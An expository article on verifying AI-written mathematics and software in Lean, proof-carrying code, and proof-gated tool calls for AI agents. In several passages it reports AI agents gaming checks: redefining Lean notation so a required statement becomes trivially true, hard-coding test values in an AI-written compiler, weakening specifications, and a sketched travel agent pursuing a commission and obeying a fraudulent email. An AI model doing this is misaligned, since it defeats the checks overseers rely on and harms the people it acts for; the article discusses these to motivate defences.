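| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | none |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | about 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | statement only | over 10,000 |

The amount of reading depends on how many of the definitions human experts have already put into Mathlib, and has little to do with the length of the proof. The Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, takes so many lines to state because Mathlib lacks several of the concepts involved.

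According to Xena, Axiom's proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the statement of the classification is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But the proof gives no protection against a definition that lets in groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove, and in the extreme case trivial.

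Separate work could close part of the gap. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, independently builds fifteen of the sporadic groups and proves how many elements each has. Trying to prove in Lean that Axiom's definitions describe exactly these groups would expose any loose definition among the fifteen. A person would still have to check the definitions of the other eleven, including the largest, the Monster.

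### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

Compiling a long AI-written proof can be difficult. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The blogger put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files, but soon ran out of memory. The blogger told Anthropic that the proof could not be judged until the code compiled. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

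Lean code that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem or leave a gap in the proof. The tool `comparator` tests for both. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it works on two files. The challenge file states the theorem, usually with `sorry` in place of a proof, and comes from someone the user trusts. The solution file repeats the statement with a proof and comes from whoever wants to convince the user. A settings file lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones, so a `sorry` left in the solution would show up as an axiom that isn't on the list.

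These checks depend on who wrote the challenge. OpenAI supplied the Lean statement for paper 194 in a folder of `comparator` challenges. A pass would confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4, but a user who didn't open the file might think it confirmed Lech's conjecture. Running more kernels wouldn't help, because every kernel would check the same corollary. Extra kernels guard against faults like the one behind the false Collatz disproof.

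### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

These questions were much easier to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, although its proof is longer than Fermat's. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who found the proof with Claude, released only the Lean code and a four-page note. Mathematicians therefore had no written argument to review, but they did have a statement of the hypothesis that Alpöge hadn't written.

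*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how number theorists had earlier added the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The definition, which Sutherland reprints, is one line. It states that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The excluded numbers are written as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, and since the natural numbers in Lean start at 0, the first is −2. The line also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean has to return something for every input.

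A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Experts can review it or check it against known theorems. The same project proved that the function's value at 2 is π²/6, that it satisfies Euler's product formula over the primes, and that it obeys the equation relating its values at s and 1 − s. An incorrect definition would be very unlikely to pass all three tests.

The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and both `comparator` and a comparison mode in con-leche matched Alpöge's theorem to it. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so the definition of the zeta function had not been changed. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof.

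Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, searched all the source files for unproved assumptions, and explained in words why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by them. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the same family of models helped write and test the proof. This would be a concern if readers had only Claude's report, but the kernels checked the proof, both mathematicians published their logs, and many other people had compiled the code themselves.

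### The written proof beside the formal one

Most AI results, unlike Alpöge's, come with a written proof as well as a formal one, and Lean checks only the formal one. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

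Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and assumes that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the expression equals 1. They asked for the argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but that does not validate the original argument.

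The cause is the way *autoformalisation*, the translation of mathematics into formal code by AI, usually works. The AI starts with a fixed formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the statement. Lean isn't given the written proof, so it can't compare it with the Lean proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

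Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about periodic functions of two variables. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. F can be written as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Each bounded derivative of F makes the wave for k smaller by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and the operation in the lemma makes it larger by at most about the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave three factors, which is enough because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs k is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma with fourth powers, so it needs one more derivative.

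By this calculation the paper's bound looks right, and the Lean bound is weaker but still good enough for the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains an error. In their second example, which concerns the pressure of the fluid, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route. In both cases the mismatch affects people who want to use the intermediate results. A mathematician who cites the bound with four derivatives has to rely on the paper's own argument, because Lean has certified only the version with five.

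Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, so a mistake in the paper would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up. The written argument is like the story of how Weis's factors were found. Multiplying the factors can't confirm that story, but the factorisation doesn't depend on it.

A mistranslated definition or statement would be more serious, and there is evidence that this happens on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, a project that Hales lists among the year's milestones. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean experts soon objected. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the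 algebraic geometry code were already in Mathlib. These complaints concern only part of the project, but the problems remained even though Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly by having other AI systems compare them with the originals.

Errors of this kind spread when others build on the code. A theorem that is weaker than its name suggests may prove less than its users expected, but later proofs that use it remain valid. If a definition is wrong, every later theorem that mentions it is about the wrong object.

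Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists, so the sentence has no faithful translation. No program can recognise all such cases. This limits any method meant to handle every text, but it doesn't prevent a correct translation of a particular paper. Human translators have no general method either.

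Lean's function for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. Code that uses it compiles even if no such number exists, and any proof is then about 0 instead. Readers of a formal statement have to know such conventions, including that Lean counts 0 as a natural number.

Translators can also compare the written and formal versions and report where they differ. Axiom's agents found 34 places where the published proof of the classification needed significant changes, besides many misprints and missing conditions, and the company intends to release the list. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows a paper's author each condition in a Lean theorem next to the assumption it came from, so that the author can confirm the match without reading the Lean proof. The tool proved 20 of 29 results in one paper about neural causal models and refuted two that could not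 be repaired. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to make the formal proof follow the written one by splitting the written proof into segments and translating them separately. So far it has demonstrated this only in Euclidean geometry.

### Accepted before anyone understands it

Some mathematicians have a different complaint that would remain even if every statement and translation were perfect. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. Friedman would claim to know that OpenAI's results are true only after studying them and becoming personally convinced. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares formal proofs to chess programs, which beat grandmasters although nobody can get any insight about chess from the numbers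 inside them. A formal proof can likewise meet the logician's definition of a proof without teaching its readers anything.

Mathematicians didn't meet Friedman's demanding standard before AI either. Few people who cited the classification of finite simple groups had read its 15,000 pages. They relied on colleagues, and a machine-checked proof gives them a better reason to believe the theorem. But the objection about understanding applies even when nobody doubts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that people wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because they hoped its methods would help with other problems. Millions of lines of code that nobody reads would not give them such methods. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) suggests that "formalisation" has come to mean both carefully clarifying an argument for people and machines alike and merely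 obtaining code that verifies the final statement.

Work to clarify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began after the proof had been verified. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into fourteen components. The hard part is an estimate for sums over prime numbers, from which a separate argument derives the hypothesis. The project had the kernel check that argument by itself, with the estimate as an assumption. Readers can therefore study one part at a time and know exactly which results it uses from the others, which is difficult with an ordinary paper of this length.

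Rubinstein wrote a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which yet had a complete proof outside the Lean code.

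## Programs delivered with a proof

A proof that teaches its readers nothing may disappoint mathematicians, but it would be enough for an operating system that has to decide whether to run a stranger's program. The system only needs to know that the program will do no harm. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that suppliers attach a proof of this to the program itself, and called the result *proof-carrying code*. (The kernel in their title is the core of an operating system, not the kernel of a proof assistant.)

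Their main example was the packet filter, a small program that selects which packets of data arriving over a network to pass to an application. Filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious program there could read or overwrite any data on the computer. The standard solution was to run filters in an interpreter that checked every memory access, which made them slow.

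### How the host checks a program

The host, the system that will run the program, first publishes a *safety policy*. The policy contains the rules that a proof may use, a *precondition* stating what the host guarantees whenever it starts the program, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula called its *verification condition*. If this formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.

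The supplier runs the procedure on the finished machine code, proves the resulting formula and sends the code and the proof together. The host runs the procedure again on the code it has received and checks that the proof proves exactly the formula this produces. If it does, the host can run the code any number of times without checking anything while it runs.

The host has to compute the formula itself, because otherwise a supplier could attach a valid proof of some harmless formula to a dangerous program. This also protects against tampering, because altering the code in transit normally changes the formula, and the proof no longer proves it. If the proof still proves the formula, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature would show only who supplied the program, and a trusted supplier can sign an unsafe program by mistake.

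### One memory read

In Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters, the processor's register r₁ holds the address of the packet and r₂ holds its length in bytes. The precondition guarantees that r₂ ≥ 64, because no Ethernet packet is shorter, and it includes this rule for every i:

if 0 ≤ i < r₂ and i is a multiple of 8, then readable(r₁ + i)

Here readable(a) means that the program may load the eight bytes starting at address a.

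Consider a program with two instructions. It loads eight bytes from address r₁ + 8 and then returns control to the host. The procedure works backwards from the end. The return adds no requirement, because this policy demands nothing of the result. A load from address a adds the requirement readable(a). The verification condition is therefore that, for all possible contents of the registers and memory,

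if the precondition holds, then readable(r₁ + 8).

To prove it, set i = 8 in the rule. The number 8 is a multiple of 8, and 0 ≤ 8 < 64 ≤ r₂, so r₁ + 8 is readable.

If the program loaded from r₁ + 64 instead, the proof would need 64 < r₂, but the precondition guarantees only 64 ≤ r₂. The formula is false for a packet of exactly 64 bytes, so it has no proof. The programmer can fix the program by making it skip the load when r₂ = 64. The procedure then produces a requirement for each outcome of the test, which is nothing more when r₂ = 64 and readable(r₁ + 64) otherwise. In the second case, r₂ ≥ 64 and r₂ ≠ 64, so r₂ > 64 and the rule applies with i = 64.

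The formal rule is slightly looser than Necula and Lee's description of it, in which a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area. For a packet of 65 bytes, the rule allows the load from r₁ + 64, which covers bytes 64 to 71, but only the first of these belongs to the packet. Reading the other seven is harmless if the host never stores anything private there. The supplier's proof can't establish that, because it assumes the precondition.

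### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a 1990s processor. IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
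| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. A theorem prover that Necula and Lee describe as a toy found each proof in five to ten seconds, after they added some facts about arithmetic to it.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard interpreter, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), was about ten times slower than the filters with proofs. Filters in Modula-3, a language that prevents unsafe memory access, were also slower, mainly because the programmer couldn't tell the compiler that packets have at least 64 bytes, so it kept unnecessary checks. The fairest comparison is with software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code, because they applied it to the same hand-written filters. The versions with proofs ran about 25% faster.

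Checking the proof takes time at the start. For the TCP filter, the host made up this time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets per second, this took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

### The program that writes the formula

In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula wrote that the host has to trust only the simple proof checker and the soundness of its own safety policy. The proof checker took about five pages of C. But the policy includes the procedure that generates the verification condition, and Appel pointed out in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that one implementation of this procedure had 23,000 lines.

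A bug in those lines would produce the wrong formula. If the procedure omitted the requirement for loads, the formula for the faulty program that reads from r₁ + 64 would be trivially true, and the proof checker would rightly accept a proof of it. The bug in the SAT encoding that adds two contradictory clauses has the same effect.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* cites a finding that early Java browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 23,000 lines would contain about seven or eight. Appel and Wang (2002), in *JVM TCB*, counted even more trusted code in the Java systems they measured, between 36,000 and 229,000 lines.

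Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, had already eliminated the need for the large procedure by describing the processor itself in logic. For each instruction, they define how the registers and memory after it depend on those before it. The definition of a load requires the address to be readable, so a program that tries a forbidden load has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state.

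Their first example is a program that loads a word from the address in r₁ and then jumps to the return address in r₇. The supplier proves an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that the program is still intact in memory and one of three conditions holds: the load comes next, with r₁ readable and a valid return address in r₇; the jump comes next, with a valid return address in r₇; or the program has already returned. In each case the next step is safe.

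Appel calls this version *foundational* because its proofs start from the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic. The description of a large part of the Sparc processor took about 1,600 lines of logic. Apart from that description and the safety policy, the host has to trust only a proof checker small enough for a person to inspect in machine code. The supplier has to prove rules that earlier systems assumed, such as "if x points to a pair of integers, the program may read both". Appel and Felty's first version couldn't handle programs that change a piece of data after creating it. According to Princeton's project page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the paper that tied all the pieces together didn't appear until 2010.

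### Why the policies stayed narrow

Necula and Lee said that producing proofs was the main practical difficulty. Their packet filters had no loops, but a program with loops needs an invariant for each one, and they had to write these by hand. They did this for a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

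Proofs can also grow quickly. Each outcome of a branch carries its own copy of the requirements for all the code that follows, so 20 branches in a row can produce about a million copies. Extra invariants limit this growth, but someone has to find them.

Researchers therefore focused on properties that a compiler could prove automatically from a program's types, mostly memory safety. These policies leave out a lot. Necula and Lee's policy, for example, set no requirements for which packets a filter should accept, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed.

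Linux now lets programs extend its kernel through eBPF, a descendant of BPF, without requiring proofs. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax*, explain that a verifier inside the operating system analyses each program and rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of such a program could send a proof that it is safe.

### When a model writes the proof

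Language models can now do what Necula and Lee's toy prover did, and much more. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so these figures aren't a ranking. The languages also differ in what users have to trust. Dafny turns a program into verification conditions and passes them to an automatic prover, as does the VCC tool that Alkassar and colleagues used on LEDA's checkers. Users have to trust both the translation and the prover, so Appel's objection applies to Dafny too. In Lean, the kernel checks every proof.

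*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system in which agents based on an Anthropic model split a proof into parts and work on them in parallel. One test used 600 verification conditions from industrial software, the same kind of formula as in the packet-filter work. In another 2026 study, the best specialised models had proved 3% of these. EasyProver proved 588 and refuted nine. A refutation is useful because it means either the program or the requirement is wrong.

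EasyProver did much worse on 2,000 new statements about Rust programs that Aeneas had translated into Lean. Given 30 minutes for each, it proved 1,054 (52.7%) and left nearly all the rest undecided. It proved 84.1% of the statements about unusual inputs and 31.0% of the explicit contracts. The Rust statements are harder because they concern real implementations. Their proofs have to show that no sum exceeds the range of a machine number, and loops again need invariants.

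Developers keep changing a program after proving it correct, and each change can break the proof. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system core, had to plan the structure of its proofs to limit the work of repairing them. The blog ImperialViolet (2026) suggests that language models may make much of that planning unnecessary. This opinion rests on limited experience, from building a decompressor for the Zstandard compression format in Lean as a test.

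A project described on the blog of the security company zkSecurity comes closest to the 1996 design. AI agents write assembly code for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean. The program never passes through a compiler, so nobody has to trust one to translate it correctly.

### A verified compression library

In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, ran the experiment with little guidance and no special tools. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that for all data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level,

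decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit came from the way Claude built the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

The theorem on its own doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. Two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other proofs in lean-zip deal with details of the format, and zlib's tests give some evidence that the library works with files from other programs.

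A blog post from spring 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent then used testing tools that feed a program damaged and unusual inputs. In 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory error in the verified code.

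It did find two faults elsewhere. One was a crash in the part of the library that opens archive files. Nobody had stated any requirement for that part, so there was nothing to prove about it. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime works, so they couldn't have exposed it. The release notes for Lean (2026) list a fix on 14 April.

The post compares this with a 2011 test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found errors in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps. Tests of this kind look for crashes and memory errors and would mostly miss wrong output. The theorem rules out wrong output when lean-zip decompresses files it compressed itself. But the tests run the real compiled program, including the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

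### Who writes the specification

A list of lean-zip's theorems shows that none of them covers archives. A theorem that demands too little, like the vacuous version of Fermat's Last Theorem, is harder to notice. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, with a specification that requires only that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. For the list −3, −5, the specification rules out the right answer, −3.

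Requiring the result to be at least as large as every number in the list is better, but 100 would still pass for the list 5, 3, 7. The specification must also require the result to be in the list, so that only 7 passes. It also needs the precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no largest number.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often AI-written programs come with a specification. They repeated a published method in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes Dafny programs for simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement for their result, probably because the example in the instructions had none either. For those programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they halt and avoid certain errors. Only 1.9% had a requirement that referred to a separate specification,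 though this may undercount meaningful requirements, since one written directly into the program can also be meaningful. Describing the programs as "99.1% verified" would therefore mislead most readers, even though Dafny checked them correctly.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects programs without a link to a specification, but this solves only part of the problem. Of 1,080 Rust programs in which every part had passed, 124 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. In a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are one likely reason, but the translation to Rust or the tests could also be at fault, and the researchers don't separate these causes. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the tests, only 535 also passed a stricter set of checks, which includes running the specification on right and wrong answers.

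De Moura argues that an AI can tailor a program to a fixed set of tests but cannot game a proof, because a proof covers every input. De Moura cites a C compiler written by AI agents, which contains fixed values that satisfy its tests. The argument holds only if the model can't change the specification, since it could otherwise weaken the specification until its program satisfies it. Ganguly and colleagues therefore have a separate agent write each statement and freeze it before the proving agent starts. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified 725 of 782 programs in a standard Dafny benchmark. According to Vempaty and colleagues, the agent also rejects programs whose requirements are missing or trivially true.

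These measures prevent cheating, but a separate agent can still misunderstand what people want. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The user writes it together with the AI, the AI writes a fast version, and a proof shows that the two always give the same result. The specification for a sorting program, for instance, could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining item, a method most people can follow and try on examples. But for a voting system or a medical device, people may disagree about what the program should do. De Moura grants that a formal specification doesn't settle such disagreements, but argues that it makes the choices public.

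Another way to find out what to prove is to ask the people responsible for the program. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Klaus's team did this for Binder, the part of Android through which apps communicate with system services. Binder's maintainer named two properties that mattered. No input from an app may make the code stop with an emergency error, and when Binder cleans up after a message, it must undo exactly what it did for that message. Using AI provers, the team has proved the first property in Lean for the code that reads incoming data.

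The proof covers a slightly modified version of the original code. Aeneas couldn't translate one kind of data structure, so the team replaced it with a plain array of bytes and added automatic checks that the two have the same layout in memory. The proof also relies on one extra axiom about the sizes of data types. The second property was still unproved in August 2026 because the team first had to translate more of Binder into Lean.

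## Actions of AI agents that carry a proof

Klaus's team set out to prove that Binder behaves correctly on every input. Nobody knows how to prove that about an AI agent that books hotels or pays invoices, because what it does next depends on a language model and on whatever the model has just read. Its individual actions are easier to check. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that an agent attach a proof to each action, as Necula and Lee's suppliers did to each program, and that the action be blocked if the proof fails.

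An agent acts through *tools*, such as programs that send an email or make a payment. In the proposed system, the agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials and other protected items. The agent can use a tool only by asking the Airlock to run it. Each request, or *tool call*, must include a Lean proof that a previously agreed contract will hold throughout the call and when it ends.

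### A travel contract

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides chose in advance rates the hotels, and its recorded rating is final. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee, which it pays to the agency once the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

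Ciliberto and colleagues sketch a session in which the agent misbehaves. It tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the call has no valid proof. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same 5. Then an email asks it to send the passport to another address, and it tries to, but that call has no valid proof either because the address isn't on the approved list. The Airlock can't detect the commission or the fraudulent email, but it doesn't need to, because neither call has a valid proof.

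### Proving that a payment stays within the budget

The contract describes the situation by a *state*, which includes the recorded payments, bookings and ratings. Each tool comes with a model listing every state that a call could lead to, including states partway through. Before a call can run, the agent has to prove two things for every state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see:

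- the model allows at least one resulting state;
- every resulting state that the model allows satisfies the contract.

Take a tool that authorises a merchant to charge up to q euros. The Airlock keeps a ledger of all the limits it has granted, which add up to b, and the contract requires b ≤ B, where B is the budget. The tool adds the new limit to the ledger before it contacts the payment provider. The model therefore allows two results: the ledger stays the same or it gains an entry of q. The contract holds in the first case because it held before. In the second case the agent has to prove

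b + q ≤ B

With €900 of the €2,000 already reserved, the agent can prove this for a payment of €1,100 but not for €1,101. If the contract hid the ledger from the agent, the proof would have to work for every possible b up to €2,000. At b = €2,000 no money is left, so the agent couldn't make any payment.

A model may leave out some inputs, such as calls that nobody should make. Those calls have no resulting states in the model, so the second condition is vacuously true for them. Without the requirement that at least one resulting state exists, the Airlock would run such calls even though nobody had proved anything about them.

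A simpler safeguard is a fixed rule, such as a limit of €600 per night. This keeps three nights within €2,000, but it forbids spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the others, which totals only €1,900. With proofs, the agent can divide the €2,000 in any way. A program that applies fixed rules must also be able to decide every case by itself. The Airlock only checks proofs, so a contract can include conditions that no program can decide in general.

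### How the Airlock checks a call

The world may change while the agent prepares its proof. The Airlock therefore keeps running a control step, which takes a new reading of the state and can close the contract if a deadline is near. Each request names the reading it relies on and a number n of control steps that the proof allows for. The Airlock then does the following:

1. It tests that the contract permits the tool and the input, that no other call has run since the reading, and that at most n control steps have passed.
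2. It builds the statement to be proved from the contract and the stored reading.
3. It gives the statement and the agent's proof to Lean's kernel.
4. If the kernel accepts and the n steps have not run out, it runs the tool once with exactly that input and discards the approval.

The Airlock must build the statement itself, for the same reason that Necula and Lee's host computed its own formula. In Lean, a dishonest producer could also redefine the notation so that the required statement becomes "true", which is easy to prove. This doesn't require a bug in the kernel. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a Lean submission system in which AI agents exploited notation in this way.

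The main theorem is that the contract holds from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests, provided certain assumptions are true. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their results in Lean, but they report no experiments, so there are no figures for how often an agent finds the proofs it needs, how long it takes or what it costs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent gets anything done, since an agent that finds no proofs makes no calls. Ciliberto and colleagues want future tests to report rejected calls and completed tasks alongside violations, because a system that rejects everything would never break a contract.

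Published speed figures are of limited help here. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar check for financial trades and cites an average time of five microseconds. Amazon measured that figure for Cedar, its language for access rules, by running a Lean model of the rules on test inputs. That time doesn't include finding a proof for a new trade.

### Proofs that hide the data

The Airlock can read the payment ledger, but sometimes whoever checks an action shouldn't see the data behind it. For example, a risk department has to know that a client's order is within the client's limit, but doesn't need to know the amount. For such cases, Gabbay proposes a cryptographic certificate, a short proof that some data, which may stay hidden, satisfy a policy.

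Gabbay first turns the policy into arithmetic. Each statement becomes an expression that equals 0 if the statement is true and is positive if it is false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "A and B" becomes the sum of the two expressions, and "A or B" becomes their product. A comparison counts as 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't. For the travel budget, the policy could be that the new total equals the old total plus the payment, and that the new total is at most 2,000. If the old total is 900, this gives:

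| Payment | New total given by the agent | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,400 | (1,400 − 1,400)² + 0 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 2,100 | (2,100 − 2,100)² + 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 2,000 | (2,000 − 2,100)² + 0 | 10,000 |

The agent then uses a cryptographic proof system to show that it has numbers that make the value 0. The receiving system checks the proof against the approved policy and rejects the action if the check fails. Gabbay gives no implementation and no figures for the computation required.

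Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system for the simpler case of one hidden amount and a public limit L. The agent first sends a *commitment* to the amount v:

C = vG + rH

Here r is a random number, and G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. C reveals nothing about v, and the agent can't later pass C off as a commitment to a different amount unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. The checker computes L·G − C, which equals (L − v)G − rH, so it is a commitment to the difference L − v. The agent proves that this difference lies between 0 and 2³² − 1, without revealing it. If the amount is above the limit, the difference is negative, and the arithmetic wraps around, as on the eight-digit processor, to an enormous number outside that range.

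On one ordinary cloud processor, the agent's side produces the proof in 6.2 milliseconds and the checker verifies it in 1.0 millisecond. The 608-byte proof is tied to one order, so nobody can reuse it for another. Agents can't write their own policies, because a hijacked agent could set a limit so high that every order passes.

The computing resources needed rise steeply for more complicated claims. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) studies how to check a proof that a formula has no solution without revealing the proof. An existing method handled 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 competition before running out of its 32 gigabytes of memory. The paper's method handled about 62% more. Proofs the size of the hexagon certificates are far too large for current methods.

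A proof that hides or compresses a language model's entire computation also takes a lot of computing power to produce. According to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), one such system takes minutes per query. Its proof shows that a particular model produced the output, but the output can still be false. In a method that needs less computation, a protected part of a processor signs a statement about which program it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes using this method to show that an agent's developer ran a published safety filter before each response. The signature would still be valid if the filter missed a harmful request.

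Checkers in these systems have also had flaws. OpenVM runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. In July 2026, Chaliasos and Pham reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditing tool had found a critical flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries. The library tests an equation that many cryptographic proofs and signatures depend on. To save work, it accepts a scaling factor from the prover. This is safe only if the factor comes from a restricted set of numbers, but the library didn't check that properly, so a dishonest prover could make any such equation appear to hold.

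The flaw was in the library, not in the part of OpenVM that proves programs ran correctly. That part would have given a valid proof that the faulty library ran as written, just as a SAT checker accepts a valid proof about the wrong formula. OpenVM's developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0. Earlier scans with general-purpose models had labelled several findings critical, but none was exploitable. The specialised tool took more than nine and a half hours, and people then confirmed the flaw.

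### When the record and the world differ

Gopalakrishna's proof covers only the amount the agent committed to, which may not be the amount in the client's order. If the limit is €1,000 and the client orders €5,000, an agent that commits to €500 can still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the computation that proving requires. One remedy is to run the proving software next to the order database and have the database sign the commitment, so that the agent never handles the amount. Another is to combine the proof with a signed statement from protected hardware about which program read the amount. So far Gopalakrishna has tested the second remedy only with a mock signing authority.

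Even if the committed amount is right, the agent might carry out a different action from the one it proved acceptable. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, therefore distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request was allowed and evidence of what then happened. The Airlock avoids a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one because the same program checks and runs the call.

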